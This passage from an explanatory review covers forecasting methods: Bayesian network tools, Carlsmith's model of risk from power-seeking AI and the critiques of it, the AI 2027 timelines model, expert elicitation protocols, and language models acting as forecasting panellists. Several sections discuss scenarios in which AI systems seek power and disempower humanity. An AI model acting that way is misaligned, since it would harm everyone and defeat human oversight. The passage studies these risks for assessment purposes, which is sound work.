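| 1 | Smoking and Cancer | 13 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 2 | Kernel Error, part 1 | 18 | 4.1 | 8.4 |
| 3 | Kernel Error, part 2 | 16 | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| 4 | Cyberattack, part 1 | 22 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 5 | Cyberattack, part 2 | 16 | 3.0 | 5.4 |

The teams outscored the individuals by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations of the individuals' scores, depending on the problem. These are very large effects, but because the experiment compared groups with individuals, it can't show how much of the lead came from the software and how much from having several people. On average, about five members of each team took part each week. If individual scores were roughly normally distributed, the best of five people working alone would score about 1.2 standard deviations above average. A team that could always identify its best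 report would therefore get most of the lead on the Cyberattack problem without using a network.

Another experiment avoids this problem. In *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020) compared 29 people who used a solo version of BARD with 30 who wrote their answers in blank Word documents. The BARD users earned 48% of the available marks and the others 32%. Counting only the questions that the problems asked explicitly, and not the marks for explanation, the scores were 48% and 20%. The BARD users had 3.5 hours to train and the others had 1.5, and the researchers assigned people by the dates they signed up for instead of strictly at random. The results still give good evidence that building a network helps individuals solve such problems.

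The team experiment also lost about half its participants in both conditions. Korb and colleagues argue that this probably didn't favour BARD, since losing a weak member changes a team's report less than losing a weak individual changes the individuals' average. The markers could often recognise BARD reports by their layout, but disguising 30 reports as coming from the other condition didn't detectably change the scores. IARPA's planned independent test ended early because too many volunteers dropped out, so all the evidence for the complete system comes from the team that built it. Both experiments scored only the written reports, so they don't show whether BARD made people more confident than their answers justified.

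### When people disagree about the diagram

Korb and colleagues gave every problem a correct answer and supplied the evidence and probabilities in the text, to make the scoring uncontroversial. They compare a network to a calculator, which gives the right result only if people enter the right numbers. The experiments therefore show that BARD helps people work out what their information implies, but not that it helps them estimate the chance that a new technology will fail, where the numbers are in doubt. Korb and colleagues call for tests in which participants have to supply the probabilities themselves.

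The choice of arrows can matter as much as the numbers. The calculation for Sam treats her two samples as independent once her drug use and medication are known, but both came from the same body. If M879 triggers false positives in some people and not in others, a false positive in the first sample would almost guarantee one in the second. With the same error rates, 990 of 9,900 innocent swimmers on the medicine would then test positive twice, instead of 99, and the chance that Sam is cheating would fall from 49% to about 9%.

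There is some evidence that people can improve their network diagrams by seeing other people's. In an experiment by Bolger and others, summarised by Korb and colleagues, people drew a network, saw other people's versions and then revised their own. The revised versions were closer to the correct one. However, the researchers supplied a set of variables to choose from and knew the correct network.

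Outside the laboratory, experts may have to provide both the diagram and the numbers. *Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks* describes how medical experts can do this with help from a specialist modeller, who puts their knowledge into the right form and points out gaps. The modeller can notice a missing arrow but can't settle a dispute in the field about whether it belongs in the diagram.

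In BARD, the facilitator makes the final decision on the group's network and may adopt a single analyst's version. If the group disagrees about whether Sam's two results are linked, its report could therefore give only 49% or only 9%. Running both networks would take a few minutes and show readers that the answer depends on a question about the medicine that a laboratory could investigate.

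## Interactive models of AI risk

An interactive model of AI risk is a calculation that people can rerun with their own beliefs. The user enters a probability, growth rate or date for each part of an argument, and a computer combines the entries by a fixed rule. By changing one entry at a time, the user can find out which matter most. BARD is similar, but the people who tested it received the right probabilities with each problem. The right numbers for AI risk are not known, so users have to supply their own.

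### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) estimates the chance that AI systems seeking power against human wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to humanity. He focuses on what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as hacking or military strategy), make plans, and understand what having power would let them do.

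The argument has six premises, and each probability is conditional on the premises above it being true. The last column shows the effect of changing one input while keeping the other five fixed.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far | Final answer if this input is ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 5.9% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 5.8% |
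| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 6.4% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 5.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

The model's estimate is about 5%. A ten-point change to the lowest inputs affects this estimate most, so a reader with little time should focus on the third and fifth premises. Raising the first five premises by ten points each gives about 12%, and lowering them by ten gives about 1.8%. Two people who agree on the model's structure but are twenty points apart on each of those five premises could therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of almost seven.

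Carlsmith found the same instability in his own views. With low and high values for each premise, his answers ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022, about a year after he first released the report, he put the risk above 10%. He says the numbers "should be held very lightly". As general reasons to doubt the argument, he notes that visions of the future this specific usually turn out wrong, and that his judgment may be biased because the people he discusses AI with most are unusually worried about it.

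Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, assigned his own probabilities to Carlsmith's six premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%, according to the Alignment Newsletter. His result is close to Carlsmith's, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because both men used the same premises.

### Whether long chains understate the risk

If each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, multiplying the probabilities is exact, even when the premises depend closely on one another. But people find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true and to adjust their estimates enough.

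Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI, and each of three premises independently has a 90% chance of being true in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. Someone who doesn't know which world she lives in gives each premise 50% and multiplies to get a 12.5% chance that all three are true. The correct answer is 36.5%, the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³. She should give 50% only to the first premise, then 82% to the second if the first is true and 89% to the third if the first two are true, because each true premise makes it more likely that she lives in the careless world.

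Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, thinks that Carlsmith made this kind of mistake. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about every step will give each one a probability of about 50%, which yields 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six. He also shows that the same method can make survival look unlikely. If survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), its probability is only 22.5%. These were not his real estimates. He used them to show that the answer depends on whether the model lists the conditions for catastrophe or for survival.

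A chain can also leave out routes to the same outcome. For instance, a company might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. Carlsmith calls his 5% a lower bound for this reason and says he would add a point or two. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thinks Carlsmith biases readers towards low numbers by asking how humanity might avoid a catastrophe instead of how it could reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely.

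Carlsmith's main reply is that some claims do need many things to be true together, and that estimating them in one step is a mistake because it hides this. His example, given in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* and again in answer to Nate Soares, is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. Where a hidden cause links several premises, he would make that cause a separate premise. He also doubts that the missing routes account for more than half of the risk. Even if they accounted for exactly half, his original figure would only double, to about 10%. He points out that humanity might survive without all three conditions in the survival chain, so the 22.5% is too low.

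Both men also gave numbers for a version with only three premises, which makes it possible to see where they disagree.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's answer if he accepted Carlsmith's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 59% |
| Unsafe but attractive systems are much easier to build than safe ones | 35% | 95% | 28% |
| Deployed unsafe systems disempower humanity | 20% | 95% | 16% |
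| **Answer** | **about 5%** | **77%** | |

Carlsmith's answer is low partly because he must think that two of the premises are more likely false than true. If he had said 50% each time, he would have got 12.5%. But the number of steps also affects people's answers. Even Soares, who was watching for this effect, got 77% with three premises and about 69% with six.

Soares and Carlsmith disagree most about the third premise. Soares expects few AI failures that cost trillions but stop short of a complete takeover. He also expects society to fail to learn from any that occur, as he thinks it failed to learn from the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling but pointed to the strong reactions to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. This disagreement is more useful than the gap between 5% and 77%, because evidence about how governments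 respond to accidents bears on it directly.

### Maps of the disagreement

An interactive map of the AI doom debate, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, automates this kind of comparison. Its makers wanted a structure that people with any view could accept, so every fork splits the future into two cases, exactly one of which must be true. The first fork separates futures in which AI makes the danger worse from those in which it doesn't. Later forks depend on whether most of the danger comes from one AI system or several, whether a single dangerous system has any internal model of the harm, and whether it expects the harm to happen.

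The user gives each branch a probability and a chance of catastrophe, and the program multiplies the two and adds up the results. For example, if someone gives AI-driven futures a 60% probability with a 10% chance of catastrophe, and all other futures 40% with a 2% chance, the total is 6.8%. The program can also compare two people's entries and find the cruxes, the beliefs that account for most of the gap between their totals. In the makers' example, raising one person's estimate of the risk from several AI systems from 10% to 15% adds 2.2 points to that person's total, which implies that they give futures with several AI systems a probability of about 44%. Agreeing on one point can push two totals further apart, because the person with the higher total may have the lower estimate on that point, and adopting the other's estimate raises their total further.

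Because the branches cover every case, the map can't miss a route to catastrophe as a chain of premises can. The drawback is that the forks have little to do with what people actually argue over. Commenters on LessWrong complained that the map leaves out how fast AI will improve, how hard it is to make AI safe and whether governments will agree on a ban. The map also includes entries for well-known figures, which an AI system generated from their public statements. Those figures have not endorsed the entries, so a crux found between two of them may not be where the two people actually disagree.

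The tree's makers report that building it led them to think more about well-meaning AI systems that make mistakes, and that they now consider this danger significantly more likely. Their new estimate may be more accurate, but Tversky and Koehler's work on unpacking predicts that people will judge a possibility more likely when they list it separately, whether or not a higher estimate is justified.

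The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project instead tried to include the detail. Its 2022 report extends an earlier diagram of the main disagreements by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. Linked sections cover how advanced AI might arise, how quickly it might improve, whether trained systems might develop goals of their own, what safety research could change, and how people might lose control. The researchers put the diagram into software that can store a probability for each box, but their report mainly explains the structure. The detail makes it easier to find exactly where people disagree, but it also makes assigning the probabilities much harder.

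### The model behind *AI 2027*

Carlsmith's first premise, that the technology will arrive in time, depends on forecasts he made outside his report. The best-known attempt to model when such technology will arrive accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario describes, month by month, how AI could become superintelligent in 2027. Its authors considered that year plausible, but none had it as their median forecast.

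The timelines model behind the story forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One of its two methods uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, a system can complete with 80% success. The model starts this "time horizon" at 15 minutes, doubles it every 4.5 months, and calculates when it will reach the level that each forecaster thinks a superhuman coder needs. It then adds a few months for costs to fall and shortens the forecast to account for AI speeding up AI research. The model repeats this calculation many times, drawing inputs at random from ranges the forecasters chose.

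The forecasters split most of their probability about equally between two curves. In the exponential curve, every doubling takes 4.5 months. In the "superexponential" curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The table compares the two curves for two forecasters' thresholds. It leaves out the later adjustments and counts a working month as about 167 hours.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Exponential | Superexponential |
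|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | about 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work (Lifland) | about 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

The thresholds differ by a factor of 80, and on the exponential curve that adds more than two years. On the superexponential curve it adds about eight months. The reason is in the formula for the time that *n* doublings take, where $T_0$ is the first doubling time:

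$$t_n = T_0\,\frac{1-0.9^{\,n}}{0.1}$$

As *n* grows, this approaches but never exceeds 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the curve reaches infinity after 45 months, whatever the starting point.

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked this out from the code. The author, a computational physicist who writes under that name, shows that the time horizon could start at a nanosecond and the threshold could be a trillion years, and the curve would still deliver a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. A Reddit user had already cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median was 2035.

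As titotal accepts, a curve that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a few years, but titotal found little support for choosing this one. The model used a fixed 10%, with no allowance for uncertainty, although this was one of its most influential inputs. The forecasters also noted that companies now release models sooner after training them than they used to, and took this as a reason to expect faster growth. If that is true, titotal replied, release dates make recent progress look faster than it was, which weakens the case for the curve.

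Lifland checked the critique for errors before publication and agreed to drop that argument. He had already revised the model, and the new version allowed for uncertainty about the 10%. He still disagreed with titotal about method. He defended the model as imperfect but the "least bad" one available, and saw an advantage in publishing it because others could then criticise it. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the challenge but argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a fit to past data.

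The episode also shows that users can change a model's inputs and still miss its flaws. *The practical value of flawed models* describes how its writer had earlier run the code, distrusted the superexponential curve and set that curve's probability to about zero. But even this careful user had not seen how strange the curve was, and had missed several of the other problems that titotal found by reading the code.

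### The rebuilt model and the 2026 forecasts

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with one that covers both the arrival of advanced AI and the speed of progress afterwards. *AI Futures Model* (2026), a news summary, notes that many of its inputs are still judgment calls, but that readers can edit them and see how the forecast dates change. The main milestone became the "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

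The forecasts have since changed considerably in response to evidence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) nevertheless moved the dates earlier, with Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder shifting from late 2029 to mid-2028.

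By August the team had accepted part of the criticism. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses", because no one knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, which they call uplift. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and doubling that gain twice would make them three times as fast as they are without AI.

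Three months later, the new model turned out to have badly underestimated how much AI was speeding up AI progress. METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. They now all expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35–65%.

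To get new dates from the old model, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated runs in which AI had produced a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. The median date for the automated researcher in those runs was February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. This filtering is a sound way to update a model whose structure is right, but the remaining runs share any structural fault in the model. Lifland and colleagues could not determine why the model had failed, and they report the simpler estimates beside the filtered ones.

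Progress that was faster than the rebuilt model predicted does not validate the 2025 curve, because the curve gives nearly the same date for any starting point. It would have been no better evidence even if that date had turned out exactly right.

Putting the November forecast into Carlsmith's model means raising the probability of the first premise from 65% to nearly 100%, which raises the estimated risk only from 5.1% to 7.9%. Any larger increase would have to come from the other premises. Lifland and colleagues believe companies are not on track to make such a system safe, and a reader who agrees would also raise the probability of the third premise.

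### When the argument itself is wrong

Changing the inputs tests a model only from the inside. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(X\mid A)\,P(A) + P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one in a million chance of catastrophe, so the reader's overall estimate should be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

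A one-in-a-thousand chance of error is a generous assumption for most arguments. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals do, and hospital studies in which 1–2% of drug doses were wrong. They say an argument can fail because its theory doesn't fit the problem, its model applies the theory badly, or its calculation contains a mistake. titotal's main objection to the *AI 2027* model was that it applied its theory badly. A reader could accept that AI progress follows measurable trends and still reject the model's curve.

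Ord and colleagues say that correcting for a possible flaw in an argument hardly matters for moderately high estimates, which might change from 10% to 10.001%. That holds when a flaw is very unlikely, but an argument about technology that does not exist yet deserves less trust. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that Carlsmith's six premises are the wrong way to divide up the problem, and otherwise accepts his estimate of 5.1%. If she would put the risk at 20% in the first case, her overall estimate is 0.7 × 5.1% + 0.3 × 20%, or about 9.6%. If she would put it at 1%, her overall estimate is about 3.9%. The correction almost always raises estimates of very small risks, but here it can raise or lower the estimate.

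### Whether using a model improves forecasts

Carlsmith, the makers of the doom map and the AI Futures Project offer no randomised test of whether their tools improve users' forecasts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that the whole field lacks both resolved forecasts for checking calibration and independent validation of its influential models. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on BARD and on splitting questions, but both used inputs that could be checked.

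It is therefore unknown whether these models make people's estimates of AI risk more accurate, and they could cause false confidence. A user who has set a dozen sliders has built a case for the answer, much like Heath and Gonzalez's participants, and a figure such as 5.1% looks more exact than the judgments behind it. The models have been useful in other ways. They showed that Soares and Carlsmith differ most over what happens after unsafe systems are deployed, and they gave critics a specific figure, 10%, to dispute. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that planners use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, without relying on the exact dates.

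Forecasts from timelines models can get some feedback soon, whereas Carlsmith's question stays open until 2070. The forecast that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 resolves in about a year. If it turns out false, someone who said 35% will have a squared error of 0.12, and someone who said 65% will have a squared error of 0.42.

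## Expert panels that follow a protocol

The numbers in an AI risk model usually come from one person or a small team. A panel offers more views, but a senior or talkative member can sway the others, and discussion tends to make people more confident whether or not it improves their answers. Expert protocols are rules for learning from a group while limiting these effects. Delphi and IDEA structure how experts exchange views, while Cooke's classical model determines how much weight each expert's judgments get.

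### Delphi

RAND researchers developed Delphi in the 1950s. A study usually goes like this:

1. The organisers send every expert the same briefing and questions.
2. The experts answer alone and write down their reasons.
3. A facilitator circulates a summary of the answers and of the main arguments for higher and lower figures, without names.
4. The experts revise their answers, and the facilitator repeats the cycle until the answers settle.

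Anonymity stops a professor from winning arguments by rank and lets people change their minds without embarrassment. But the process is slow. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, say a typical three-round study takes three to four months. They also cite a 1990 assessment of five US nuclear plants that took several hundred experts several years.

In MIT's Delphi study *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be 85% or more. The risks surely overlap, so the combined chance implied by these estimates is lower, but giving experts feedback on one risk at a time doesn't prompt them to check whether they believe the total.

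### IDEA

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. The experts first research the question and answer it alone. They then see one another's answers and discuss them, usually with a facilitator who asks for the reasons behind unusual figures. Each expert then privately gives a second estimate, and the organisers average these. Unlike in Delphi, the experts argue with each other directly, and nobody has to agree.

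For each quantity, experts using IDEA give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies between the two extremes. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018) explain in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* how to convert the ranges to the same confidence level. If an expert gives a range of 20 to 40 with a best guess of 30 and is 60% sure of the range, the organisers get a 90% range by multiplying the distance from the best guess to each end by 0.9/0.6, which gives 15 to 45. This rule of thumb may not widen the range enough if the expert hasn't thought about extreme cases.

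### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA normally give everyone equal weight. Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), tests the experts first. Besides the real questions, each expert answers questions from the same field whose answers only the organisers know. For every quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time, below the middle value 50% of the time and below the high value 95% of the time.

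The organisers then calculate two scores. Statistical accuracy measures how well the true values fit those four percentages. It starts from

$$2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

where *N* is the number of test questions, $s_i$ is the share of true values in band *i*, and $p_i$ is the ideal share. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a figure at least this large by bad luck. The second score, information, is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight at all.

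In this invented example, a panel of three experts answers ten test questions, with a cut-off of 0.05. It must also judge whether melting ice sheets will raise sea level by more than 50 centimetres by 2100.

| | Dana | Erik | Farah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values in the four bands (ideal: 0.5, 4.5, 4.5, 0.5) | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
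| Information | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Weight | 51% | 49% | 0% |
| Chance of more than 50 cm | 10% | 20% | 70% |

An equal-weight average gives 33%, and Cooke's weights give 15%. Farah gets zero weight because six of the ten true values fell outside her 90% ranges. Erik's narrower ranges nearly make up for his lower accuracy, but his weight depends heavily on luck because there were only ten test questions. If one more true value had fallen below his low figure instead of just above it, his accuracy would have dropped to 0.06 and his weight to 16%.

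### What averaging does and what discussion adds

A panel's average forecast will look good even if the protocol achieves nothing. Suppose three people give an event 10%, 30% and 80%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.81, 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.447. The average of their forecasts is 40%, with a squared error of 0.36. The difference, 0.087, is the variance of the three forecasts. The same identity holds for any set of forecasts, so the squared error of the average forecast can never exceed the average of the members' squared errors.

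Discussion can also make individual estimates more accurate without improving the panel's average. If all three people move halfway towards the group's average, they end up at 25%, 35% and 60%. Their mean squared error falls to 0.382 and they agree more, but the panel's answer is still 40%. Discussion improves that answer only if people who started further from the truth move more than people who started closer to it. The right test is therefore whether the panel's average is more accurate after discussion than before.

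Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed tests of Delphi in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. Delphi groups beat the average of separate individual estimates in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary face-to-face groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two, but did not consistently beat other structured methods. This is good evidence that feedback adds something to averaging, but it doesn't show how much, because the counts don't include the size of each difference. Rowe and Wright also warn that laboratory versions of Delphi differ in important ways from the original.

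The most useful test of IDEA compared its estimates with real outcomes. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), 76 people of varying expertise, randomly assigned to eight groups, forecast 14 events and conditions on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. Group averages were almost always more accurate than individual estimates, and estimates improved after discussion. Discussion helped partly by clearing up different readings of the questions. But every group held a discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second try.

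Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) also used IDEA on geopolitical questions from the IARPA tournament and found that discussion helped. All these questions resolved within months or a few years. A panel can expect to gain from averaging on any question, because that gain is arithmetic. The gain from discussion depends on whether better-informed people are also more persuasive, which nobody has tested on risks decades away.

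### Disputes over how to average

Critics of Cooke's model, such as Clemen (2008), objected that it overstates its performance by using the same test questions to weight the experts and to judge the result. Colson and Cooke (2017) responded in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* with data from 33 professional studies. They set the weights using some of the test questions and scored the panel on the rest.

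When all the questions were used both to set the weights and to test them, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. The results were more mixed when 80% of the questions were used to set the weights and the rest to test them. The performance-weighted panels had only about three-quarters of the statistical accuracy of the equally weighted ones, but their ranges were about twice as informative. Performance weights had the higher combined score, accuracy multiplied by informativeness, in 26 of the 33 studies. Anyone who cares more about avoiding surprises than about narrow ranges could still reasonably choose equal weights.

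Researchers also disagree about what to average. Suppose one expert's 90% range for a quantity is 0 to 10 and another's is 90 to 100. Averaging the ends gives 45 to 55, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities instead gives a distribution with one peak near 5 and another near 95. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) found that averaging the ends worked better for professional forecasts of growth and inflation. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021) found the opposite for single best estimates from expert panels. Taking the middle of an equally weighted combined distribution improved accuracy by 46% over averaging the experts' middle values, and adding performance weights raised the improvement to 65%.

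For yes/no questions about rare catastrophes, the method of averaging the estimates can matter more than any of this. If four experts give 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 50%, the mean is 14%, the median is 3%, and averaging the log odds gives 2.6%. Scoring forecasts against outcomes has shown which method works best in other fields, but no such scores exist for catastrophes.

### SaferAI's risk models

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, uses IDEA to turn the results of AI tests into estimates of harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the method and apply it to cyberattacks. They multiply four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. For example, if 100 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year,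 5% succeed and each success costs $2 million, the expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 15 per group and the success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises to $240 million.

The chance of success depends on a chain of steps, such as getting into a network and writing the malicious software. The researchers first estimate each quantity for attackers without AI, mainly from historical records. They then choose a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for testing AI systems, and order its tasks by difficulty. Experts see about five of the tasks. For each one, they estimate how likely an attacker would be to complete the step with an AI system that can reliably do that task but no harder ones. Their answers give a curve relating benchmark score to risk, so the researchers can estimate a new system's risk from its score without a new panel.

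The experts follow the IDEA protocol, do simple calibration exercises and answer superforecasters' questions about their reasoning. A computer then simulates the whole chain thousands of times, drawing on each expert's estimates equally often. One model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

Murray and colleagues tested one part of the process by deliberately changing three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, before sending them to a specialist reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three, but that doesn't show that the other nine were right. More worryingly, two panels in an earlier SaferAI study gave different estimates of the chance that an attacker with AI help would succeed in developing malicious software. According to Lorenz and Fritz, the estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. Gaps like that grow when the steps' probabilities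 are multiplied together, as with Carlsmith's premises.

The method also tends to understate risk in some respects, because its scenarios lean towards attacks that have happened before, it leaves out routes to success that the modellers didn't list, and it doesn't properly capture rare, very costly events. Murray and colleagues acknowledge all three limitations and propose to check the models by publishing predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps attackers. One model already predicts a sharp rise in one type of ransomware attack per criminal group once AI systems master a particular benchmark, a change large enough for security firms to notice. But AI capabilities and attackers' habits change at the same time, so it would be hard to tell what caused the rise.

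### Checking a model before anything has happened

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Several of its writers are members of the SaferAI team, so some of the problems it lists are weaknesses in their own method. The hardest problem is the lack of known outcomes. Insurers can check a flood model against records of floods, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, and the models are meant to prevent the events that would create one.

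The workshop discussed several substitutes. Modellers can vary each input, as users of the interactive models do, to find where an error would matter most and focus their effort there. This doesn't show whether an input is wrong, but checking part of the model with an experiment can, for instance by measuring how much AI helps novice hackers with a task.

Participants also favoured building several different models and comparing them, as climate scientists do. Jackson and colleagues point out that weather forecasters get well-calibrated results by combining models. But they see new outcomes every day and can weight each model by its past performance. Without outcomes to check them against, several AI risk models may agree because they share an assumption. They might all treat their inputs as unrelated, for example, as most current models do, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious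 software is probably also good at hiding it. Dropping this assumption adds work, because a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related.

Some participants doubted that more detail was worthwhile when the data are so poor, since it can make an estimate look more accurate than it is. They also disagreed about who should supply the numbers. Few specialists understand both AI and, say, biological weapons. Generalist forecasters are easier to find, but it is unknown whether they can judge how much a particular AI capability helps with one step of an attack. Asking AI systems is the cheapest alternative.

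### Language models as panellists

Lorenz and Fritz ran the whole Delphi procedure with language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Five copies of a model played different experts, such as a threat analyst and a malware researcher. Another copy summarised their answers anonymously, and the five then revised their answers.

The researchers first asked the panels to predict an AI system's known score on a cybersecurity benchmark, given the scores of other systems. Across three benchmarks, the two most capable models in the study missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while predicting the mean of the other scores missed by 12 to 20. When the researchers hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, the link between predictions and results mostly disappeared, which shows that the panellists used knowledge about the systems. But the panellists answered only once, with no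 feedback from the mediator, so this test doesn't show whether Delphi improved their answers. Their stated ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

On the malware questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came within an average of 5 points of one of SaferAI's two human panels, closer than the two panels were to each other. Anthropic's Opus 4.1 was 12.8 points away from the same panel. The models did less well when they had to extrapolate. Lorenz and Fritz repeated an earlier study in which specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For strong warming by 2050, the human panel's middle estimate was 120 millimetres, while both models' were about 65.

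Averaging helps a panel only when its members' errors differ, so a panel of copies of one model benefits less than a panel of people. Averaging five experts' estimates removes 80% of the error variance if their errors are independent and similar in size, but only 8% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. In the study, giving one model different expert roles changed its first-round answers by only 2.4 points, and after feedback the roles were just 0.5 points apart. Two different models playing the same role were 4.8 points apart before feedback and 4.4 afterwards. Because feedback produced agreement within each panel without bringing the two models much closer together, disagreement between models is a better guide to uncertainty than agreement within one.

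The most useful result was the AI panels' error in estimating how much victims pay in ransomware attacks. Their figures were far too low compared with the human experts'. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment was $550,000. Most of the AI panellists had multiplied the two and started from about $165,000, but the question was meant to cover only victims who pay. Once Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human ones. The human panel's answer revealed the problem, the models' written reasoning made its cause easy to find, and rerunning the panel took little effort.

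### Debiasing instructions for AI forecasters

If a language model takes the place of an expert, the organisers might give it the advice that helps people. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), including Mellers and Tetlock, who led the human tournament work, tested this in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They used 37 instructions, each added to a plain request for a probability. Four language models from 2024 answered 100 yes/no questions that resolved that December, after the models' training data ended. The table shows how some of the instructions changed the Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale, with negative numbers showing improvement.

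| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 |
| List reasons for and against | −0.009 |
| Be careful about overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Be careful about anchoring | +0.001 |
| Break the event into parts | +0.007 |
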